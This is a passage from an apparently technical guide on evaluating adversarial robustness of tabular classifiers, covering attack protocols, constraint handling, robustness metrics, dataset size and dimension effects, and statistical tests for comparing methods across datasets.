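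| How invalid rows count | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Like any other row | 40/100 | 40% |
| As failed attacks | 85/100 | 85% |
| Not at all | 30/45 | 67% |

None of these scores measures robust accuracy against an attacker limited to valid records. An attack that considered only valid changes from the start might succeed on 50 rows, which would put robust accuracy at no more than 50%. Counting invalid rows as failed attacks, as *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) does, can only overestimate robust accuracy against such an attacker. Leaving invalid rows out can overestimate or underestimate it, because each classifier is then scored on different rows.

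*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026) uses the CaFA attack on three tabular datasets to compare an ordinary neural network with two kernel machines, which predict from a weighted sum of a row's similarities to the training rows. The study leaves out invalid rows. Each cell below gives the accuracy at L∞ budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.075, after the attack's final step, which tries to repair invalid rows.

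| Dataset | Neural network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 42.0 / 38.1 / 31.5% | 31.1 / 36.8 / 32.2% | 63.5 / 56.4 / 41.8% |
| Bank Marketing | 84.3 / 80.8 / 64.6% | 85.7 / 85.6 / 85.9% | 75.0 / 66.2 / 70.8% |
| Adult | 64.2 / 61.3 / 60.0% | 51.2 / 45.4 / 40.0% | 38.0 / 33.7 / 30.4% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than the network on Phishing and Bank Marketing, and less robust on Adult. The result on Adult is clear, but at the two smaller budgets, only the recursive feature machine beats the network on Phishing, and only kernel ridge regression beats it on Bank Marketing.

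Some scores also rise with the budget, which can't happen to true robust accuracy on a fixed set of rows. On Phishing, kernel ridge regression goes from 31.1% to 36.8% when the budget triples. On Bank Marketing, before the repair step, it scores 91.9% at the largest budget, more than its clean accuracy of 89.7%. The study therefore can't show how much of the reversal on Adult comes from the classifiers and how much comes from which rows stayed valid. Class imbalance may also contribute, because about 88% of the rows in the original Bank Marketing data belong to one class.

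### Applying the rules during the attack

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured the effect of the evaluation protocol directly. They kept the data split, model, budget and random seed the same and changed only how the attack dealt with the rules:

- **No rules.** The attack can produce any record within the budget.
- **Filtering afterwards.** The same attack runs, and the researchers then discard invalid records.
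- **Repair during the attack.** After each step, the attack restores some of the rules. On Lending Club, a table of loans, it recalculates the monthly instalment from the loan's amount, interest rate and term.
- **Repair and fixed columns.** The attack also leaves alone any column that a real attacker couldn't change, such as a credit bureau's records.

The table shows how many valid records changed a neural network's prediction, averaged over three seeds.

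| Dataset | Filtering afterwards | Repair during the attack | Repair and fixed columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (loans) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

At least 2,800 valid attacks worked on Lending Club, in a test set of about 27,000 rows, but a researcher who only filtered the results would conclude that almost none did.

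The increase from 2,071 to 2,832 shows that the attack with repair alone was far from exact. Fixing columns takes options away from the attacker, so it could never make an exact attack succeed more often. The increase probably happened because the repair step restored only some of the rules. Without fixed columns, 22% of the attacked records were still invalid, compared with none when the columns were fixed. On IEEE-CIS, fixing columns removed most of the successes, probably because the network relies on columns that a real attacker can't change.

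The protocol also changed which model ranked first. Zeng and colleagues used the black-box Square Attack here and scored models by PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks rare frauds above legitimate records (1 is perfect). On IEEE-CIS with no rules, the neural network ranked first with 0.109 and XGBoost last with 0.037. After filtering, XGBoost ranked first with 0.548 and the network last with 0.432. The network's PR-AUC without any attack is 0.433, so the filtered ranking probably reflects the models' performance on unaltered data.

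### Using several attacks

Gradient attacks such as PGD follow the slope of a model's loss, but a decision tree's output is flat except for sudden jumps, which gives them no slope to follow. A gradient attack therefore leaves a tree's score unchanged, even if the tree is fragile. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) uses three black-box attacks for tree ensembles instead.

No single attack is always strongest, even against neural networks. Simonetto and colleagues compared a gradient attack with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate records. Against a network design called VIME, the gradient attack was stronger on loan data, lowering robust accuracy to 2.6%, compared with 24.1% for the search. On botnet traffic, the gradient attack had no effect, leaving robust accuracy at 95.1%, while the search lowered it to 40.8%.

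Simonetto and colleagues found that the gradient attack gets weaker as the rules linking features become more complex. The botnet table has 756 features and 360 such rules, so a researcher using only this attack could conclude that networks are more robust on this wide table.

Black-box attacks can also reveal misleading gradients. Yadav and colleagues tested a Laplacian random feature classifier, which is an approximate kernel machine, on KMNIST, a set of images of handwritten Japanese characters. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 84.6% under a gradient attack but 30.1% under a black-box one. A Gaussian support vector machine scored 83.0% and 90.1% under the same two attacks. The random feature classifier would rank first under the gradient attack alone, although its true robust accuracy is at most 30.1%.

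Every classifier should therefore face the same set of attacks, and a row should count as robust only if it withstands all of them. Taking a classifier's lowest score across the separate attacks is less strict. If two attacks each succeed on 20 of 100 correctly classified rows, with no rows in common, the classifier scores 80% against each attack but 60% against both combined.

Testing every method with the same attacks can still favour one of them. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks were designed for neural networks and may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They think an overestimate is unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces.

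### Raising the effort until scores settle

An attack that stops too early can make a fragile model look robust. When Simonetto and colleagues first used 100 rounds of search on the botnet data, a network design called RLN had a robust accuracy of 94.0%, almost the same as TabTransformer's 95.3%. With 200 rounds, the robust accuracy of both RLN and VIME fell below 40%, and with 1,000 rounds it fell to zero, while TabTransformer's barely changed.

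Running the gradient attack longer or allowing it larger changes made little difference on this dataset. A score that has leveled off under one attack may therefore still drop under another. Researchers should increase the effort separately for each attack, method and dataset, and report where the scores level off.

Some results show by themselves that an attack isn't working properly. A larger budget should never raise robust accuracy, and an attack with many steps shouldn't do less damage than its one-step version. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* describes such an anomaly from earlier experiments, where PGD did less damage than FGSM, its one-step version.

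### Upper and lower bounds

When an exact attack is too slow, any attack still gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and verification gives a lower bound by proving for some rows that no change within the budget alters the prediction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* notes that the best possible attack and the best possible verification give the same robustness radius.

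Suppose a tree has a robust accuracy of 62% under an exact attack. On the same rows, a forest scores 75% under an approximate attack, and a verifier proves that its predictions are both correct and robust on 58% of the rows. The forest's true robust accuracy is between 58% and 75%, so we can't tell which model is more robust. If a better verifier raised the lower bound to 66%, we would know that the forest is more robust on these rows, but the usual uncertainty from a small test set would remain.

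Researchers can also compare an approximate attack with an exact one on smaller versions of the models, such as forests with only a few trees, where the exact attack is feasible. If the approximate attack misses many more adversarial examples for one method than for another, its results on the full-sized models may have the same bias. This check isn't conclusive, because an attack that works well on five trees may work badly on a hundred.

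### Random noise of the same size

Comparing an attack with random noise can show whether the attack does more than disturb the data. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, November 2026) used this control on two tables of network traffic, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. It tested XGBoost and the foundation models TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL in five trials, each with 2,000 labelled rows and 1,000 test rows.

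For each model, they trained a neural network to imitate its predictions, attacked the imitation, and tested the original model on the resulting rows. For comparison, they also changed each feature by a random amount between −ε and ε. The attack's advantage is the share of correctly classified rows whose prediction it changes, minus the share whose prediction the random noise changes.

| TabICL, attack's advantage over noise | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.50 |
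|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 35.1 points | 0.6 points |
| N-BaIoT | 0.1 points | 51.4 points |

On CIC-IDS2017 at the larger budget, noise changed TabICL's predictions almost as often as the attack did. TabICL is fragile in that setting, but the attack's high success rate is weak evidence that the attack is well designed. On N-BaIoT at the same budget, the attack was far more effective than noise.

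The number of features affects this control too. For a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1, random noise shifts the score by about ε/√3, however many features there are. The strongest attack shifts it by ε√d if the weights are equal, which is √(3d) times as much. This ratio is 3.5 with 4 features and 13 with 57. Even a mediocre attack should therefore easily beat noise on a dataset with many features.

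Doing better than noise therefore doesn't show that an attack is close to exact. The imitation networks agreed with the original models on 98% to 99% of unaltered rows, but may have agreed less often on altered rows near the decision boundary.

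## Experiments that hold the dataset fixed or vary it on purpose

When researchers test two methods with the same attacks on one dataset, differences in n and d can't explain the gap in their robustness. But they also can't tell from one dataset whether that gap would change with n or d. To find out, they have to vary n or d on purpose, and most ways of doing so change something else too.

### Treating both methods the same

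Both methods should use the same splits and the same scaling, with each column's minimum and maximum taken from the training rows alone. Suppose payments run from 0 to 2,000 euros in the training rows, but one test row has a payment of 10,000. Scaling on all the rows would raise the largest change an attacker can make to a payment at ε = 0.1 from 200 euros to 1,000. Scaling on the training rows turns the 10,000-euro payment into 5.0. Clipping it to 1 would be a mistake, because that would move the row 40 times as far as the attacker can.

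Some models then rescale their inputs again. TabPFN, for example, standardises every column (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*). The budget ε should apply before this step, because otherwise the same ε would allow different changes for different models.

Tuning effort should also be equal. Hollmann and colleagues gave each method they compared with TabPFN the same tuning time, from 30 seconds up to 4 hours, but equal time doesn't mean an equal number of settings. If a tree takes one second to train and nine seconds to attack, ten minutes is enough to compare 600 settings by clean accuracy but only 60 by robust accuracy. Another option is to use default settings, as Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018) did for both methods in *Random forest versus logistic regression*, because many practitioners use them that way.

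Tuning on a small table is noisy. A validation set made from a fifth of haberman's 244 training rows has only 49 rows, so a robust accuracy of 70% on it has a standard error of 6.5 points. If 20 settings were equally good and their scores independent, the best validation score would be about 12 points too high on average. An unbiased final score therefore requires rows that were not used for tuning.

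The rule for choosing a method's settings matters as much as the time spent tuning them. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods for predicting the time until an event, such as a patient's death. They tuned each method once for each of three validation scores. Choosing XGBoost's settings for accurate probabilities instead of correct ranking lowered its probability error by 0.083 and hardly changed its ranking score. For random survival forests, the same switch changed the error by only 0.001.

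Different hyperparameters can maximize clean and robust validation accuracy. Suppose a tree learner has 80% clean and 50% robust accuracy at depth 8, but 78% and 65% at depth 3. A researcher who tunes the baseline for clean accuracy and a new method for robust accuracy could find a 15-point gap in robust accuracy even if both are this same learner.

The example also shows why experiments need to control for model size. Yang and colleagues limited all their trees and forests to a depth of five, which keeps a defence from doing better just by growing shallower trees. Researchers can also train the undefended learner at several depths to see how much of a defence's gain comes from size alone. In a linear model, size and d can't vary separately, because every column has one weight. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) varies them separately by training neural networks on synthetic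 data. Both affected how well a privacy attack could identify the rows a model was trained on.

### Defended and undefended versions

An undefended version of each model shows how much a defence adds. Yang and colleagues express this as a ratio:

$$\text{defscore} = \frac{\text{average distance to an adversarial example, defended}}{\text{average distance to an adversarial example, undefended}}.$$

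The table shows their results for adversarial pruning with r = 0.3. All the distances are L∞ distances from an exact attack.

| Classifier and dataset | Undefended distance | Defended distance | Defscore | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN, diabetes | 0.035 | 0.164 | 4.69 | 69.5%, 66.0% |
| 1-NN, cancer | 0.137 | 0.193 | 1.41 | 95.0%, 95.0% |
| Tree, diabetes | 0.085 | 0.189 | 2.22 | 71.5%, 67.0% |
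| Tree, cancer | 0.255 | 0.303 | 1.19 | 93.0%, 96.5% |

Defscore can rank several defences for one classifier on one dataset, because they share a denominator, but it can't rank classifiers or datasets by robustness. Pruning's defscore for 1-NN is more than three times as high on diabetes as on cancer, but the defended cancer model is more robust, with a distance of 0.193 compared with 0.164. The diabetes score is high largely because the undefended model was so fragile. The same thing happens within the diabetes dataset, where 1-NN has a much higher defscore than the tree but a shorter distance after the defence.

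A classifier can also have a high defscore because it no longer distinguishes the classes. If it always predicts the same label, it has no adversarial examples, so its adversarial distance and defscore are infinite. On diabetes, a 3-NN classifier trained on data pruned with r = 0.5 gave every row the same label and had an accuracy of 66.0%. Yang and colleagues left its defscore blank. A 1-NN classifier trained on the same pruned data had the same accuracy but a defscore of 10.7.

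The row counts support the earlier suspicion that pruning left mostly majority-class rows. A constant prediction is 66.0% accurate, so 132 of the 200 test rows belong to the majority class. If this is the diabetes table that Vos and Verwer use, about 500 of its 768 rows belong to that class, which leaves about 368 of them in the training set. Pruning kept 379 training rows at r = 0.3 and 370 at r = 0.5, slightly more than deleting the entire minority class would have kept.

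A paper that reports defscores should therefore print both distances, the clean accuracy and the majority baseline beside them.

### Counting only the rows a model gets right

Yang and colleagues average each classifier's robustness over only the rows it classifies correctly, which favours classifiers that get the difficult rows wrong. Suppose a test set has 60 easy rows and 40 hard ones close to the opposite class. Model A classifies all 100 correctly, with a robustness radius of 0.20 on the easy rows and 0.02 on the hard ones. Model B has the same radius on the easy rows but misclassifies all the hard ones. Model B's average radius is then 0.20, while Model A's is 0.128.

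| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average radius, correctly classified rows | 0.128 | 0.200 |
| Average radius, counting errors as zero | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.01 | 100% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | 60% | 60% |

Model B looks 56% more robust on the first measure, although A does at least as well on every row. Averaging over only the rows that both models get right would give them equal scores, because it leaves out the 40 rows on which they differ. Robust accuracy over all the test rows avoids the problem.

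Keeping the misclassified rows can also understate an attack's success if the attack accidentally corrects some of them. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) attacks phishing detectors and defines success as the drop in the share of phishing detected, divided by the original share. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 phishing pages, and an attack hides 60 of those but exposes 5 that the detector had missed. The success rate is then 55/90, or 61%, although the attack hid 67% of the detected pages. A real attacker would not alter pages that the detector already misses, so researchers should count a row as an error if the classifier gets it wrong either before or after the attack.

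### Varying the number of rows

To measure the effect of n, researchers can train on nested subsamples of one table and keep the test set fixed:

1. Set aside the test rows.
2. Shuffle the training rows, keeping the class proportions roughly constant throughout the order.
3. Train each method on the first 25 rows, then the first 50, 100 and 200.
4. Attack the same test rows each time, with the same budget.
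5. Repeat with new shuffles and new test sets.

Because each subsample contains the smaller ones, a change in the score comes from adding rows rather than replacing them. The fixed test set keeps test-set noise and the accuracy ceiling from changing with n.

Rescaling each subsample by its own range can accidentally change the attack budget. In a normally distributed column, the range averages about 4.5 standard deviations for 50 random values and 6.1 for 500. A budget of 0.1 of the range therefore grows from 0.45 to 0.61 standard deviations, and the stronger attack could hide a real gain in robustness from the larger sample. Setting the budget once, from the full training set, prevents this.

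The best settings also change with n, so each size needs its own tuning, but smaller samples leave fewer rows to tune on. Trees may grow with n, which can make the attack slower or weaker. The spread over repeats can also be misleading, since results at the largest size agree partly because they come from nearly the same data. Two random subsamples of 200 rows from haberman's 244 training rows share about 164 rows on average, while two subsamples of 50 share about 10.

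Couronné and colleagues drew random samples from a medical dataset with 11,183 rows, taking 50 at each of four sizes from 500 to 10,000. Random forest and logistic regression both became slightly more accurate on clean data as the samples grew, and the gap between them stayed about the same. The researchers cross-validated within each sample, so larger samples also had larger test sets, which makes the spread of the scores shrink faster than it would with a fixed test set.

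### Adding columns

Researchers can add columns that contain no information about the class. Hollmann and colleagues added copies of real columns with their values shuffled, which keeps each column's distribution but breaks its link to the class. TabPFN's clean performance barely changed, while that of an ordinary neural network dropped.

Under attack, a noise column can do harm in two ways. It can lead the learner to a worse classifier, and it gives the attacker another value to change. Attacking the wider model twice separates these effects, once with the added columns locked and once with every column open. In the earlier example with four informative columns and 53 irrelevant ones, robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 would be:

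| Training columns | Columns the attacker can change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 informative | All 4 | 69.1% |
| 4 informative, 53 noise | The 4 informative | 69.0% |
| 4 informative, 53 noise | All 57 | 48.8% |

Almost the entire loss comes from the attacker's access to the new columns.

Noise columns also change other parts of the experiment. They push rows farther apart, which can raise the ceiling given by the matching bound. They can also change how a method works. For example, a random forest by default considers about √d randomly chosen columns at each split. With 57 columns it considers seven, and the chance that these include at least one of the four informative ones is only about 42%.

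The effect of adding features also depends on how the attack budget is set. For linear models, *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) finds that adding features usually reduces robustness most when the L∞ budget is proportional to the L2 length of the input. If a typical scaled value is 0.5, that length is about 1 with 4 columns and 3.8 with 57. A budget of a tenth of the length would let the attacker change each feature by up to 0.1 in the 4-column table and 0.38 in the 57-column table.

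Duplicating columns is a useful control because it adds no information and doesn't change the L∞ distance between any two rows. If robust accuracy falls, the cause must be the way the method uses the copies or the attacker's freedom to change them separately. Forcing the copies to stay equal during the attack distinguishes these causes. Under L2, duplicating every column multiplies all distances by √2, so a fixed attack budget becomes smaller relative to the distances between rows. Duplicating only one column gives it extra weight in an L2 nearest-neighbour classifier, which can change the classifier's predictions even without an attack.

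Correlated columns are harder to interpret. If a researcher copies a column and adds random noise, the copy contains no information about the class that the original lacks. A second blood test with its own measurement error does add information, because averaging the two results reduces the error. The noisy copy and the second test might have the same correlation with the original column, so the correlation alone doesn't show whether a new column adds information.

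### Removing columns

Removing columns reduces d without inventing data, but it also removes information. Couronné and colleagues kept one to six randomly chosen columns of their seven-column medical dataset. Logistic regression and random forest both became more accurate with more columns, but random forest gained more and overtook logistic regression. The result could come from the number of columns or from the greater chance of including particular useful ones.

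The order in which columns are removed affects the result. If the least predictive columns go first, robustness may improve because the attacker can no longer change values that the model hardly needed. Clean accuracy soon drops if the most predictive columns go first. Using random orders averages over these cases, and any ranking of the columns should use only the training rows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could vary the number of inputs by resizing the same photographs, but tables can't be resized this way.

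To study only the effect of what the attacker can change, it is better to keep the column and prevent the attacker from changing it, because the model and its clean accuracy then stay the same. Removing the column changes what the attacker controls, but it also changes the information available to the model and the distances between rows.

### Synthetic tables with a known optimum

With synthetic data, researchers can choose n and d freely and sometimes calculate the best possible robust accuracy on new rows. In the earlier example, the four informative columns have class averages of 0.35 and 0.65. At ε = 0.1, the attacker can move these averages to 0.45 and 0.55. No classifier can then exceed 69.1% accuracy, and a linear classifier with equal weights reaches that figure. Adding irrelevant columns doesn't change this optimum. With 53 irrelevant columns and 100 training rows, the ordinary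 linear learner had a robust accuracy of 20.8%, so the 48-point gap was due entirely to imperfect learning.

Adding informative columns changes the task because it raises clean accuracy. As d grows, the researcher can hold either clean accuracy or the strength of each column constant, but not both. To keep clean accuracy at 93.3% with 57 equally strong columns, the researcher would have to reduce the distance between each column's class averages from 0.30 to about 0.08. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 could then make the two classes identical, and no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy under attack.

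Synthetic columns are also usually simpler than real ones. An experiment with independent, normally distributed features can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in real patient data.

### An experiment with noise instead of attacks

Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested TabPFN on synthetic tables that varied in several of these ways but always had two informative columns. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random row of one class above a random row of the other. It was 0.974 on the starting table, which had 1,500 training rows and six random columns in addition to the informative ones.

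| What changed | Range | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Total columns, by adding random ones | 4 to 512 | 1,500 rows |
| Correlated columns | 1 to 128 | 512 columns in total |
| Training rows | 1,500 to 12,000 | 8 columns |
| Share of wrong labels | 0% to 35% | 6,000 rows, 16 columns |

ROC-AUC stayed high in all four experiments. Hu and Ghelichi also recorded the model's attention, the weights that control how much each column influences the others. The two informative columns still received the most attention when the added columns were random. Correlated columns sometimes took the place of one of them, but this did not lower ROC-AUC.

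These results concern random noise, not changes chosen to do the most harm. Small weights that hardly matter under random noise can add up under attack, as in the example with 53 irrelevant columns. Djilani and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 9.0% to 30.8% for TabPFNv2. Wrong labels can also do more damage when chosen deliberately. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, lowered the accuracy of TabPFNv2 and similar models with changes aimed at how each one makes predictions, such as flipping the labels of the rows that receive the most attention.

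The study is also limited as a test of n and d. The test set was always as large as the training set, so the scores became more precise as rows were added. The study included no other model for comparison, so the results can't show whether TabPFN tolerates extra columns better than a random forest would. It also varied rows and columns separately and never used fewer than 1,500 rows, so it doesn't cover a table with, say, 300 rows and 500 columns.

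### A regression over many datasets

Because experiments on one table may not carry over to others, Couronné and colleagues also compared random forest with logistic regression on 243 datasets. Random forest's lead had a correlation of 0.33 with the number of columns and −0.03 with the number of rows, which agrees with their experiment on the medical dataset. But they warn that dataset properties are correlated with each other. *Don't dismiss logistic regression* finds that random forest leads by an average of 0.061 in ROC-AUC over 556 datasets, and by 0.077 on those with 50 to 2,500 rows and 5 to 110 columns. Since the second figure comes from restricting both n and d, it can't show which of them matters.

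A mixed-effects regression estimates the two effects together. Let y be the robust accuracy of method m on split s of dataset k:

$$y_{mks} = \beta_0 + \alpha_m + (\beta_n + \gamma_m)\log_2 n_k + (\beta_d + \delta_m)\log_2 d_k + u_k + v_{ks} + e_{mks}.$$

One method serves as the reference, and its α, γ and δ are zero. For this method, β_n and β_d give the change in robust accuracy when n or d doubles. For any other method, the interactions γ and δ give the change in its lead over the reference with each doubling.

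We model u and v as random effects drawn from normal distributions. The dataset effect u represents how much easier or harder a dataset is for every method, and the split effect v represents the same for a test set. Both methods share these effects, so subtracting one method's score from the other's cancels them, as in a paired comparison. The term e is the remaining noise.

Dening and colleagues fitted a similar model to their 49 datasets, with a random effect for each dataset. DeepHit, a neural network, ranked near the bottom on datasets with under 5,000 rows and first on larger ones, but its probability error rose with the number of columns. When some results come from different papers, the model can also include a random effect for each paper, as in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025).

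### Reading the coefficients

In this invented example, each score is an average over the same splits for both methods.

| Rows (n) | Columns (d) | Method A | Method B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 70% | 72% | −2 |
| 1,600 | 5 | 78% | 74% | +4 |
| 400 | 20 | 64% | 74% | −10 |
| 1,600 | 20 | 70% | 78% | −8 |

Setting the logs to zero at 800 rows and 10 columns makes the coefficients easier to read. With B as the reference, the fitted values are:

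| Coefficient | Value in points |
|---|---|
| B's robust accuracy at 800 rows and 10 columns | 74.5 |
| A's lead there | −4.0 |
| Change for B when n doubles | +1.5 |
| Change for B when d doubles | +1.5 |
| Change in A's lead when n doubles | +2.0 |
| Change in A's lead when d doubles | −5.0 |

For a dataset of average difficulty, the model predicts 74.5% for B and 70.5% for A, so A is four points worse on average. But on a table with five columns, it predicts that A will be ahead once there are more than about 570 rows. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports estimates of this kind for search models, and adds a random effect for each search query because every model answers the same queries. An attack study could similarly add a random effect for each test row.

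The example's four datasets are too few to support these conclusions. The fitted leads are each off by one point, so both interactions have a standard error of one point. Fitting A's lead takes three coefficients, which leaves only one degree of freedom, and the 95% interval for the effect of d is about −18 to +8 points per doubling.

More splits wouldn't solve this, because method A may do better than method B on one table for reasons unrelated to n or d, and that advantage would show up on every split. The regression therefore needs a further random effect for each combination of method and dataset. Without it, the regression would treat 100 splits of four tables as 400 independent pieces of evidence about n and d. Each method appears three times per dataset in Dening and colleagues' model, but the model has no such term, so its intervals for the interactions may be too narrow.

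### When n and d rise together

Suppose there are eight datasets, two at each of four sizes:

| Rows (n) | Columns (d) in the two datasets |
|---|---|
| 250 | 4 and 8 |
| 500 | 8 and 16 |
| 1,000 | 16 and 32 |
| 2,000 | 32 and 64 |

The correlation between log n and log d is 0.91. If A's lead falls by four points whenever both n and d double, the cause could be n alone, d alone, or a gain of two points from n combined with a loss of six from d. The predictions of these explanations differ only within the four pairs of datasets that have the same n.

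If the lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 4 points for other reasons, the 95% intervals are:

| Effect on A's lead | These eight datasets | Eight datasets with the same spread but no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling n alone | ±8.0 points | ±3.3 points |
| Doubling d alone | ±7.3 | ±3.0 |

The estimated effect of doubling both dataset size and dimension is much more precise, at ±3.3 points even in the correlated datasets. A correlation of ρ between size and dimension multiplies the variance of the estimate of each separate effect by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 6 here, so it would take about 48 datasets with this correlation to match the precision of eight without it.

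Collections of real datasets can have less obvious weaknesses. For the seven datasets listed in the first section, the correlation between log n and log d is 0.32, but without spambase it is −0.32. Spambase alone accounts for about 70% of the variation in log n, so an estimated effect of n would mostly reflect how spambase differs from the other six. In Yang and colleagues' nine datasets the correlation is 0.49, and the three with at least 12,000 training rows are all image datasets reduced to 25 columns, so a regression can't separate the effect of their size from the effect of being images.

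Researchers can remove the correlation between the number of rows (n) and columns (d) by varying both on purpose. *Simulations for novel problems in recommendation* (2021) describes studies that draw many smaller datasets from a larger one and regress scores, including robustness, on their properties. A researcher could similarly draw subsamples from each parent table with every combination of 200, 400 and 800 rows and 5, 10 and 20 columns, which makes the correlation zero within each parent table. Subsamples of the same table still share its peculiarities, so eight parent tables provide only eight independent measurements for estimating how the effects of n and d vary between tables.

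## Combining results from many datasets

Researchers who study robust classifiers often test several methods on several datasets and then name one method as the best overall. Which method they name can depend on how they combine the scores.

### How the usual summaries can disagree

Suppose researchers test three robust tree learners, A, B and C, and an ordinary tree on four datasets, and measure these robust accuracies:

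| Dataset | Rows (n) | Ordinary tree | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 70% | 76% | 77% | 78% |
| 2 | 700 | 4% | 68% | 69% | 72% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 40% | 66% | 50% | 48% |
| 4 | 50,000 | 50% | 57% | 58% | 54% |

Each of the three learners comes out best by at least one common summary.

| Summary | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean robust accuracy | 66.8% | 63.5% | 63.0% | A |
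| Average gap to the ordinary tree, in points | 25.8 | 22.5 | 22.0 | A |
| Average ratio to the ordinary tree | 5.22 | 5.19 | 5.35 | C |
| Mean rank (1 is best) | 2.25 | 1.75 | 2.00 | B |
| Wins | 1 | 1 | 2 | C |

A has the highest mean because of dataset 3, and without that dataset it would have the lowest. The average gap in points always ranks the methods in the same order as the mean, because it subtracts the same number (here 41) from every method's mean. The ratio depends almost entirely on dataset 2, where the ordinary tree scores 4% and the ratios are 17 or more.

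B has the best mean rank because it never comes last. But it would lose its lead over C if A were removed, because B and C would then each come first twice and have equal mean ranks. A count of wins includes only first places, so it doesn't penalize C for coming last on both large datasets.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, argues that averages are meaningful only if scores on different datasets are comparable, as they might be for records of one disease from several hospitals. Robust accuracies are often less comparable than that, because the highest achievable accuracy at a given perturbation budget varies so much between datasets. A mean can also hide a reversed ranking on a single dataset, such as Adult, where the kernel machines did poorly.

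### When a method is missing from some datasets

If C runs out of time on datasets 3 and 4, its mean over the datasets it completed is 75.0%, and it moves from last place to first. A method can even lead without being better on any dataset. One that finished only the two small datasets, and scored a point below A on both, would average 71.0% against A's 66.8%.

Researchers can avoid this by averaging only over the datasets that every method completed. The means are then 75.0% for C, 73.0% for B and 72.0% for A, but they describe only small tables. Alternatively, researchers can score unfinished runs as constant predictions, as Vos and Verwer did, but the average then partly measures speed.

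### Comparing two methods with the Wilcoxon test

To test whether one method is better in general, researchers can treat each dataset as a single observation. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods:

1. Average each method's scores over the splits of a dataset, then subtract B's average from A's.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. Differences of equal size share the average of their ranks.
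3. Add up the ranks of the differences that favour A, and separately those that favour B.
4. Take the smaller sum, T, and calculate the chance of a value that low if every difference were equally likely to favour either method.

For example, A and B might differ as follows on eight datasets:

| A's lead (points) | +6.0 | +4.1 | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.5 | +1.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
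| Rank | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The ranks in B's favour add up to T = 3. Eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of signs, and B's ranks add up to 3 or less in five of them: no ranks, 1 alone, 2 alone, 3 alone, or 1 and 2 together. The two-sided p-value is 2 × 5/256, or 0.039. The sign test, which only counts wins, gives p = 0.29 for six wins out of eight.

A paired t-test on the same differences also gives a p-value of about 0.04. But if A's largest lead were 30 points instead of 6, the t-test's p-value would rise to about 0.20, even though A would have done better, because the outlier increases the estimated noise by a larger factor than the average. The Wilcoxon result would stay the same, because 30 would still have rank 8.

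Demšar compared the tests on real results by drawing ten datasets at random from a collection of forty and repeating this 1,000 times. The Wilcoxon test found significant differences more often than the t-test in almost every setting, and the sign test found the fewest. This doesn't prove that the Wilcoxon test's extra findings were correct, because nobody knew which methods were truly better.

The Wilcoxon test, unlike the sign test, still assumes that a larger difference on one dataset means more than a smaller difference on another. Rescaling each dataset's scores by its ceiling and majority baseline can reorder the differences and so change the Wilcoxon p-value.

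### The fewest datasets that can give a significant result

If A wins on all N datasets, the Wilcoxon test and the sign test both give their smallest possible p-value, 2/2ᴺ, which is also the minimum for McNemar's test with N disagreements. So neither test can reach the 5% level with five or fewer datasets, however large A's leads are. Demšar's table for the sign test lists five wins out of five as significant, but the exact p-value is 0.0625.

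Correcting for multiple tests raises the minimum number of datasets. When a new method is compared with three others, Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0167, which takes at least seven datasets.

Some researchers test each dataset separately and count only the significant wins, which Demšar argues throws away evidence. If classifier A beat classifier B on all 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin, the count would be zero, even though luck could hardly explain the result. The problem is especially serious for small datasets, where McNemar's test misses many real differences.

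### Comparing several methods with the Friedman test

For three or more methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the k methods on each of N datasets and checks whether their mean ranks R_j differ by more than chance would explain:

$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right], \qquad F_F=\frac{(N-1)\,\chi_F^2}{N(k-1)-\chi_F^2}.$$

The second statistic is a less conservative version of the first. A significant result shows only that some of the methods differ. To find out which, the Nemenyi test compares every pair, and two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least this far apart:

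$$\mathrm{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

The value of q comes from a table and grows with the number of methods.

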